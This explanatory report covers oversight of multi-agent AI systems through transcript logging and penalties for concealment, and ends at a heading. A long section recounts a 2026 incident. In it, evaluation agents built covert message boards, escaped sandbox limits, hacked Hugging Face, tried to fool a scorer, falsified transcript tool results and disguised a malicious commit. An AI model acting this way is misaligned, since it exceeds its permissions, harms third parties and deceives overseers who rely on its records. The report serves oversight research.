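# Logging AI agents' transcripts and penalising concealment as oversight of multi-agent systems

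## The proposal and what it depends on

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a messaging service. Companies increasingly run agents in groups. A software firm might have three hundred of them, some writing code, some testing it and some assigning work to the others, all exchanging messages. In a day they could produce more text than the firm's staff could read in a month, and somewhere in it one agent may have told another to skip a security check and leave that out of its report. One proposal for overseeing such a group has two parts. The firm records and reviews everything the agents write and do, and it penalises agents for hiding things from the reviewers, heavily enough to outweigh what they gain by it.

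The three hundred agents form a multi-agent system, a group of agents whose actions or messages affect one another, whether or not anyone intended it. The operator is the company or person that runs the agents and is responsible for them. For each agent, the operator can keep a transcript, which is an ordered record of one run. It contains the agent's instructions, messages, tool calls and their results, as well as its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. A transcript is one kind of log, a term that covers any stored record of events, including network traffic and the computer's own activity. The agent's reasoning and messages are its own account of its work, while a network log is recorded independently of that account and can contradict it.

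A monitor is a person or program that examines agent activity while it runs or soon after, and can raise an alert. An audit comes later, when the operator or an outsider examines the stored records. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies already use separate AI models to read the transcripts of their internal agents and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers then judge the flagged activity.

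Concealment is an act intended to keep a reviewer from learning what an agent did. The agent might omit a step from its report, alter an entry, disguise a message, or move a conversation to a route that the operator does not record. Intent is hard to attribute to software. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, consider it nearly impossible to prove whether an agent built on a language model intended to coordinate with others or did so by accident. An operator would have the same difficulty proving that an agent intended to conceal something, and would have to rely on signs it can check, such as a report that omits an action recorded in the network log.

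### The case for it

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example in which an agent reads a company's customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company has to establish what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that in most current systems nobody could answer these questions with confidence, because the records lack the intermediate steps or because someone could have changed them without leaving a trace. A full and trustworthy record would answer all three questions and let the operator find and correct the fault, whether it lay in the agent's instructions, permissions or training.

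A system that blocks forbidden actions one at a time still needs a record of what its agents did, because a sequence of actions can be impermissible even if each step is allowed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats the sequence as the unit of harm: what the agent retrieved, which policy the surrounding software checked, which person it consulted, and where the command ran.

The penalty for concealment is meant to influence an agent that has already broken a rule. If the operator punishes only the breach, an agent trained to avoid penalties does better by hiding it, because it might escape punishment and faces no extra penalty if caught. Adding a separate penalty for concealment means that an agent caught hiding a breach is punished more than one that reports it. This added penalty must be larger when discovery is less likely.

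Idowu and colleagues describe several ways to penalise an AI agent. A developer can give the agent a negative reward during training, which makes the penalised behaviour less likely to recur. An operator can take away a tool or a communication channel, or shut the agent out of the system temporarily or permanently. Penalties such as fines can also fall on the operator, and probably have to, since a company may have its own reasons to discard an embarrassing log.

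The proposal needs both logging and a penalty for concealment. Logging alone gives an agent no reason to keep its conduct where the log can capture it, and there would be nothing to base a penalty on without a log.

### Where it comes from

Record-keeping of this kind is much older than AI. Large commercial aircraft in the United States must carry a voice recorder and a data recorder. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* explains that these help the agency's investigators reconstruct the events before an accident. Finance offers a precedent for penalising a missing record in itself. In August 2024, the US securities regulator settled charges against 26 firms for failing to preserve electronic communications, and three that had reported themselves paid less, according to the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024). The US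 aviation regulator, by contrast, undertook not to use cockpit voice recordings in civil-penalty cases, to encourage operators to install recorders voluntarily.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the general case for visibility into AI agents when agents still struggled with simple tasks. They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examined measures for obtaining it.

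An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs, such as a request to a bank, so that the other party knows an agent is involved and perhaps which one. A card attached to the identifier could name the agent's user, developer and operator, so that an investigator knows whom to approach. Real-time monitoring flags bad behaviour as it happens, without requiring anyone to store anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes abusive text messages without keeping the chat. Because it needs an immediate decision, it suits clear rules, such as a ban on a certain tool, better than matters of judgement. They also note that a monitor of single agents would miss some offences, such as price-fixing, which takes a group and might appear as a correlation between the prices that several agents set.

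Activity logs, the third measure, keep selected inputs and outputs for later study. Chan and colleagues wanted the level of detail to rise with the risk of the work. They expected that some logs would have to last longer than the agents they described, because a user can start a new agent to continue an old one's work. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a shorter account for general readers, Chan argues for keeping logs in addition to monitoring, mainly because people may not recognise a harm until long after it occurred.

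The 2024 paper presented these measures as options and did not call for their immediate adoption, partly because of privacy. When an agent acts for a person across much of that person's life, a log of the agent is close to a log of the person, and some cloud providers were already promising business customers that they would not keep logs. Measures that rely on a central operator also do not cover people who run agents on their own hardware. Chan and colleagues concluded that visibility helps people decide how to act but is not enough by itself.

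Penalties are a small part of their paper, and the ones they discuss fall on people and companies. For example, a bank might refuse agents that carry no identifier, or a court might be more lenient towards a user who had followed the visibility rules. Idowu and colleagues come closer to the proposal's penalties for concealment by applying tools from cartel law to agents. They define sanctions as penalties that make the expected payoff from collusion lower than the payoff from compliance, and they add leniency for the first agent to come forward with evidence. They target secret cooperation between agents, which is narrower than concealment in general, but the reasoning is the same.

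### Five conditions

For logging and costly concealment to work, five things have to go right in turn:

1. The record captures the act.
2. The record stays intact, or any alteration shows.
3. Review finds the act.
4. The reviewer traces it to the right agent or operator.
5. The consequence changes later behaviour.

Nian and colleagues add a complication to their email agent example that illustrates the first condition. Before sending the offending email, the agent had tried to send a different one, which a policy check blocked. The agent reworded the message, tried again and got a human's approval. If the log holds only the database query and the final email, the run looks clean, and the auditor cannot tell whether the agent was trying to get round the policy.

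Oversight can also fail at each later step. The log may record the blocked attempt but sit in an ordinary database table, where the agent or an embarrassed employee can delete the entry. If the entry survives, it may be one line among several hundred thousand that nobody reads. A reviewer who does read it may blame the agent that sent the text when another agent wrote it and both worked through one shared account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* notes that sharing accounts makes attribution difficult. Even if the reviewer identifies the right agent, the operator may shut it down and start a fresh copy of the same model an hour later, with the same habits, in which case the four earlier steps achieve nothing. Idowu and colleagues raise a version of this last problem, in which a developer escapes a sanctioned model's reputation by releasing a slightly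 altered model under a new name.

All five conditions must hold for a case to lead to a useful consequence, so moderate reliability on each gives poor reliability overall. If an operator met each condition in nine cases out of ten, and failures were independent, only 59 per cent of cases would lead to a useful consequence (0.9⁵). Real failures are unlikely to be independent. An agent that conceals will do best where the operator is least reliable, so the least reliable condition matters more than the average.

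Nian and colleagues reach a similar list by asking what an auditor needs for a defensible verdict. They require a usable record of each action, coverage of its context, enough information to decide whether the action complied with policy, a recoverable chain of responsibility, and protection of the evidence. They argue that any one of these can fail while the other four hold. Their framework does not cover what happens to the offender after the verdict. It also treats the speed of detection as a measure of quality rather than a requirement, so a system could qualify as auditable even if violations in its logs went undetected for months.

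One of their results is that nobody can check a rule from a log that omits the information the rule depends on. Suppose an agent may use a certain tool only after a user has approved it. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent kept the rule, however many other events it contains. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but it has a serious consequence for the design of logs, because a single missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check.

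Operators' ability to meet the conditions today varies. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The report describes some of the ten as well established and easier to put into practice, but it describes multi-agent systems as an area of continuing research.

### The doubt about scale

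In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) accept the aim of monitoring AI agents but argue that no mature infrastructure yet exists for doing so in real time at the volume and complexity of current use. They observe that regulators and AI developers now agree that safe use of agents requires such monitoring.

Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Logging every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents would make storage and processing impractically expensive. More money would not fully solve the problem, because the data is scattered among companies that do not share it. Detecting problems adds to the expense. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that a real-time check on its models' outputs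 could raise the cost of running them by over 20 per cent. People must then review the alerts, and Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres report burnout. The bank's reviewers would also have to judge whether an agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory. An earlier report that Srikumar co-wrote, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, likewise warned that monitoring could cost about as much as the agents themselves and could overwhelm the people in charge.

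These points are not equally strong. Srikumar and Nguyen give no figure for the bank's logging bill. They also report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its detection check from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light test on all traffic and keeping the heavier analysis for the small share that the test flags. Capturing the record doesn't seem to slow agents down much either. In a test by Nian and colleagues, software that checked each action before it ran and wrote a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. That figure excludes storage and human review, and the doubt about human review is the hardest to answer.

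Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies match monitoring to risk. An agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications, and neither needs a log of every reasoning step. They also want a shared format for agents' records, with privacy protections built in from the start. This advice is sensible for a bank with a limited budget, but it is hard to reconcile with the full proposal, because agents could conceal their activity in whatever the operator chooses not to log. Srikumar and Nguyen cite network security, where engineers log perhaps one packet in a thousand. Sampling at that rate is enough to show the general pattern of traffic, but if applied to messages between agents, it would catch at least one message of a ten-message plan only about one time in a hundred. Sorting agents by risk leaves a similar gap in a multi-agent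 system, because a lightly monitored agent can pass messages for a closely monitored one.

Some critics would replace monitoring with confinement, which limits what agents can reach and do. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that confinement works only against failures that somebody has predicted. Their article appeared on 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion by what turned out to be OpenAI's agents. The agents had found ways around the controls on their internet access, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that about 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board.

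## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Two reports on the intrusion came out together on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* from its own investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reconstructs the agents' activity from records that OpenAI gave them. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

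The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure their full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct access to the internet, but the agents could fetch software packages from a shared store that OpenAI hosted internally.

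Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among them.

### The signs before July

Agents began leaving messages in the package store in May, during training runs unconnected with ExploitGym. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and started writing their own. The shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages also let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using information from the notes.

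Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, after agents had scanned the research network for open connections. Staff traced the scanning to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call responders advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

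The agents' heavy use of the store continued for another week and made it unavailable late on 4 July. When responders investigated the outage, they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the store. They shut it down, kept a copy of its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a clean replacement on 6 July. They also told the software's developer about the flaw that the agents had exploited. OpenAI let its cyber evaluations resume on 7 July.

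This response dealt competently with a software vulnerability but not with the agents' habit of communicating. OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand the significance of the messages. Its responders, however, had identified the board on 27 June. The record had captured the conduct, a monitor had flagged it and people had traced it to a particular evaluation, so most of the conditions for effective oversight were met. The last condition was not met because the discovery had no consequences for the agents and did not reach the people who could have seen why it mattered.

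After the incident, OpenAI searched the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. It found that the agents' probing of forbidden infrastructure had increased during the run, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Some agents had been rewarded for tasks they solved by such means, which made the behaviour more likely to recur. The evidence was in the transcripts, but OpenAI did not measure the trend until this search.

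### The new board and the attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. By the following afternoon, some were exchanging messages through the replacement store by a new method. Late that evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help in another part of the store, which became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

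By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI notes that it trained the internal model while agents were using the earlier board.

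Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task and could have submitted the flags for full marks. Judging by their written reasoning, they held back because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check.

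Most of what the agents did over the next two days followed from this mistake. They tried to replace the target programs with easier versions, falsify their transcripts, and interfere with the scoring. One agent became a central organiser and sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this organiser, directly or through other agents.

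The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. The agents hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs on the company's site, or details of how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it made one of the company's servers disclose confidential data. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production machines.

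News of each success brought in more agents. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, and about 700 agents took part in all. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a process on one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, but the investigators did not check these labels in detail.

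At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, though they think an outside process probably ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Detection on 19 and 20 July

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

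The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned a separate episode. Agents in later runs had gained control of machines inside OpenAI's research infrastructure, and the security tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected with the package store. That afternoon, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the security tool's own credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert.

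On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

By then, OpenAI had stored messages about the attack for nine days, but it took a comparison with the victim's records to show what they were. OpenAI concedes some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and claims the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

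### What the agents hid, and from whom

The agents mostly tried to hide their actions from the scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. They thought it would look for the first place where the flag appeared, so they called an agent "poisoned" once its transcript contained a flag it had obtained in the wrong way. A poisoned agent had reason to tamper with its transcript, both to stage a capture that looked legitimate and to remove the evidence that it had seen the flag earlier.

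Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 transcripts for signs of this. At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering. They think this figure is too low because the model applied the definition narrowly. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, were around 50 per cent.

A smaller number succeeded in falsifying their transcripts. On 9 July, an agent announced that it could insert false text into tool results and shared its method on the board. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had altered tool results in their own transcripts. Two days later, agents could make a transcript show one command when a different one had run. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the result.

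The investigators found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since the search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main board. Some falsifications may also have been good enough to escape notice, though Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler cases and found none. They argue that agents capable of hiding their tampering completely would have left some intermediate attempts behind. This inference is reasonable, but it cannot exclude a rare success. The agents also had to prepare each falsification through actions that did appear in the transcript, so a reviewer who read the whole run could have noticed the preparation.

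Nobody found a case of an agent removing or rewriting an earlier entry. Agents did edit and delete the log files they could reach, but these were local copies. The investigators read transcripts recorded by a separate system. Many agents worked this out, and some then considered forcing their computing environment to reset, which would have wiped the most recent part of the transcript, including evidence of the attempt. Wijk and colleagues are nevertheless fairly confident that no agent managed this by 13 July, because the messages on the board record a long series of failures. They are not as confident about the following week, when agents had much deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

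The agents made no comparable effort to disguise their reasoning. The investigators looked for agents trying to manipulate their own chain of thought to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it, and many agents openly described their plans to deceive the scorer. The investigators are unsure why the agents were so open. One possibility they suggest is that the models learned that scorers do not look at their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. Their openness made the audit much easier.

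Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check blocked their next step. They seldom wrote about avoiding detection by people, and the examples the investigators found were weak. In one of the clearer cases, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it temporary diagnostics. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. This is only partly reassuring, because a tool result falsified to fool a machine would also mislead a person reading the same transcript.

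Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One agent decided not to take part. Another asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

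A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after finding a private key in some logs. Idowu and colleagues' proposal of leniency for the first agent to come forward would require a reporting channel that agents know about and a reason to use it.

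### Whether the tampering reached OpenAI's logs

OpenAI's report acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the evaluator, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". It does not mention the 96 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues, however, state that the transcripts they received from OpenAI contained tool outputs that agents had altered.

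The two accounts agree about deletion, since neither describes an agent successfully changing a stored entry. They also agree about scoring, but only trivially, because if OpenAI had no scorer that read transcripts, a false entry could not have changed a score.

OpenAI may mean that its logging system stored exactly what the tool returned, and that no agent altered the log. That would be consistent with the METR and Redwood finding, because the agents had interfered with the tool and the log then accurately recorded a false result. A tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes, would not have helped, because nobody changed the entry after it was written. On this reading, OpenAI's assurance is weaker than it sounds, because a monitor that relied on the log would still have received a false account of what the agent did.

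Alternatively, OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different record, made where the agents could not reach it, and its statement would then be entirely true. OpenAI does not describe such a record, and Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer would have used transcripts like the ones they saw. A third possibility is that OpenAI had not observed the falsified results when it wrote the sentence. The investigators had at least told it about them, in a draft of their new findings sent on 19 August, a week before both reports appeared.

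The accounts are therefore compatible only if "affected" means altered after storage, or if OpenAI has a better record that it hasn't described. OpenAI could settle this by checking whether the 96 false results also appear in the logs its monitors use. Until it does, an operator would be unwise to treat a tool result in a transcript as independent evidence when the agent can interfere with the tool.

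### The investigation as a test of auditing

OpenAI planned a two-day visit for Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then invited them back twice. They spent six days on its premises in total, about as long as the main period of activity they were studying. The changes in their conclusions between visits show how much an audit depends on which records the auditor receives.

The investigators began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received another 200 or so during the visit. The full contents of the message board, about 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. (Most entries were fragments of files, so the number of messages and files is much lower.) On the second visit, in early August, the investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written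 each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the main board, bringing the total to about 1,300. Many were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators discovered the falsified tool results only at this point, because an earlier search for deception had missed them. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public would probably not know that agents had successfully tampered with their transcripts.

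The investigators repeated their tracing test on the larger set. They found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and linked six more to a likely author. They concluded from this that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main board. The transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it, because resets had erased some passages and other transcripts ended early. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication that passed through the package store. Agents also exchanged some files on outside services, but the investigators believe these were a small share of the total.

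These figures are good for a reconstruction after the event, and any auditor could copy the method. Messages and transcripts came from different systems, so each could expose gaps in the other. Both could still miss an agent that avoided the board and left no transcript that OpenAI's search would pick up.

Establishing when things happened took considerable work, because the transcripts recorded roughly when each run began and ended but gave no times for the actions in between. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, although the worst estimate was about nine hours out. Anyone could post on the board under any name, so the investigators initially doubted whether each name belonged to a single agent. They became confident only when they could match messages to transcripts.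 Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one had accidentally impersonated another.

There were too many transcripts for a team of three to read, so the investigators used AI agents to analyse them. This took about $400,000 worth of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it by hand.

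Most of the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe the model as often unreliable. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summary of the malicious change labelled as diagnostics did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. The investigators noticed no outright lying, but they are not confident they would have detected it.

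This weakness affects some of their findings more than others. A person can check in a transcript that a result reads "SPOOFTEST" when it should read "REAL". The finding that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving humans is more affected because it relies on a search in which the model might have missed such reasoning or judged it too leniently.

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the quality of the company's response. OpenAI had shut off access to the internal research model, so the investigators could not run it. The company could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms of the work. The private draft contained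 more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, and the report paraphrases others. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

Outside readers criticised the terms. Some thought the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, given that agents had gone on to take over parts of OpenAI's own systems. Others objected to using a participating model as the analyst, saying this would fail completely if models were really conspiring with one another. One critic refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could delete text and could decline to invite the same people next time. That critic praised the investigators'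 work but wanted companies to grant the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has in aircraft accident investigations, and suggested legislation if they would not.

The criticism of scope seems the most serious, because no outsider was allowed to examine the decision of 27 June to let the evaluation continue. That decision may be the most instructive failure of the incident, and it is known only from OpenAI's account. OpenAI did hand over more records when the investigators showed that the first selection was inadequate, and it let them publish a finding about falsified transcripts that its own report omits. Both actions are hard to reconcile with a simple cover-up.

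### How far the case can be generalised

The incident shows that a large group of agents can organise itself through a channel that its operator never intended, even while the operator is recording much of what the agents do. It also shows that agents can put false information into their own transcripts. Although well documented, this is a single case, so operators cannot use it to estimate how often to expect either behaviour. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

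The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, set some of them tasks that could not be solved as intended, and allowed some to run for days. They worked without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, and that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they are carried out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The outside investigators had no mandate to check these results.

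OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of circumstances. That may be true of the attack on Hugging Face, but the communication behind it was less unusual. Agents had built one board in May and, after OpenAI removed it, built another within three days. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise boards since at least May.

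The case offers only limited evidence about penalties. Many agents acted as though a reviewer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. This expectation influenced them, since they warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks. But they kept cheating, and the expectation led many to look for ways to falsify the record. They had no reason to think that hiding the cheating would add to the penalty for it, and agents that already considered themselves disqualified had little to lose by trying to hide it. Nobody has rerun the evaluation with a separate penalty for concealment, so the incident cannot show whether one would have kept the agents honest.

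## Recording what agents do and protecting the record

OpenAI's transcripts of the July incident gave no times for individual actions, included some false tool results, and lacked passages that resets had erased. An operator can prevent the first problem by storing a time with each entry. False results and erased passages are harder to prevent, because they depend on where the recorder runs and what the agents can access.

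### What a useful record holds

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant agent to pay a printing firm's invoice for $900. The assistant passes the job to an invoice agent, which checks the invoice and looks up the firm's bank account. The invoice agent tells a payment agent to send the money, which goes to a stranger's account. The table lists each field that a full record of this case would contain, with a question that nobody could answer from the record without that field.

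| Field | Entry in this case | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Message, with sender and recipient | The invoice agent gives the payment agent an account number ending in 52 | Which agent supplied the wrong number? |
| Time | Payment at 10:40, manager's approval at 10:42 | Did the money leave before the manager approved? |
| Tool call | The payment agent sends $900 to the account ending in 52 | Did the payment agent use the number it received? |
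| Tool result | The supplier database returns an account ending in 17 | Was the database wrong, or did the invoice agent ignore it? |
| Reasoning | The invoice agent writes that a note in its memory is newer than the database | Why did it choose the wrong number? |
| Memory reads and writes | An agent saved the note four days earlier, after reading an email | Where did the number come from, and which other runs used it? |
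| Delegation | Manager to assistant to invoice agent to payment agent, for one invoice only | On whose authority, and within what limits, did the payment agent act? |
| Model version | The operator replaced the invoice agent's model the night before | Did the fault arrive with the new model, and do other agents share it? |
| Permissions | The payment agent needs approval before paying a new account | Did the payment agent break a rule? |

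With all nine fields, the company can see several faults to correct. An agent saved a bank account number from a fraudulent email without checking it, the invoice agent trusted that note over the database, and the payment agent did not wait for approval. If the memory entries were missing, the invoice agent would seem to have invented the number, and the company might replace the model but leave the false note in memory, where another agent could use it.

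Logs need separate entries for memory because it connects runs that otherwise look unrelated. Chan and colleagues suggest recording when an agent uses external memory, how long it has been running and how much computing power it has used. They add that an investigator may have to combine two agents' logs if one agent is in effect a continuation of the other.

The model's name may not identify the exact version used. A request for "gpt-4o" might go to a dated version of that model, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains, so the log should record both the name requested and the name of the model that answered. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy or modify an agent at almost no cost. An agent's identifier is therefore most useful if it changes whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

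The reasoning can tell an investigator where to look, but the investigator should check it against the tool calls and memory entries.

### Trace identifiers and the OpenTelemetry conventions

The three agents in the example might run on different machines and write to different logs. A trace identifier is a code that the software attaches to every record arising from the same request, so that an investigator can collect them. Within a trace, each operation has its own record, called a span, with a start time, an end time and the identifier of the operation that started it. The payment would produce a trace like this:

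```
Trace 7f3a: pay the printer's invoice
  1  assistant agent
     2  invoice agent
        3  supplier database lookup
        4  memory read
        5  payment agent
           6  payment request to the bank
```

Starting from the payment request, an investigator can follow the identifiers back through the payment agent and the invoice agent to the manager's request.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for this kind of data. It set up a group for generative AI in April 2024, at first to standardise records of calls to models. The group's conventions now also cover agents, tools, quality scores and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Greptime, whose database stores such records, the MCP conventions address the problem that an agent and a tool's server produced separate traces with nothing to connect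 them. The traces can be connected only if the software on both sides passes the trace identifier along in a standard form.

The conventions are usable but unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release, so field names may change. Wang lists operations for planning, running a tool and using memory, but warns that each appears in a trace only if the agent's software has been built to emit it.

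They also require less information than the payment investigation needs. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the record of a call to an agent has only two fields that are always compulsory, the type of operation and the model provider. Software should include the agent's identifier and version if it has them. Instructions, messages and the list of tools available to the agent are optional. OpenTelemetry recommends leaving out the list of tools by default because it can be large, although it is the closest of these fields to a record of what the agent could do.

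The trace also doesn't record who authorised the agent or what it was allowed to do. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* observes that the agent fields identify which piece of software ran, which a developer needs to know to fix a fault. An auditor wants to know who authorised the agent, under what constraints, and whether it kept to them. In the example, the trace would show that the invoice agent called the payment agent, but not that the manager had authorised only one payment.

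Even the link between a calling agent and the agent it calls can be hard to find. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, began recording this link in July 2026. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, anyone who wants to use the link has to extract it from free-form tags by looking for special prefixes. A general monitoring program that wasn't built to look for those prefixes would miss the delegation, even though it was in the log.

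### What the record misses

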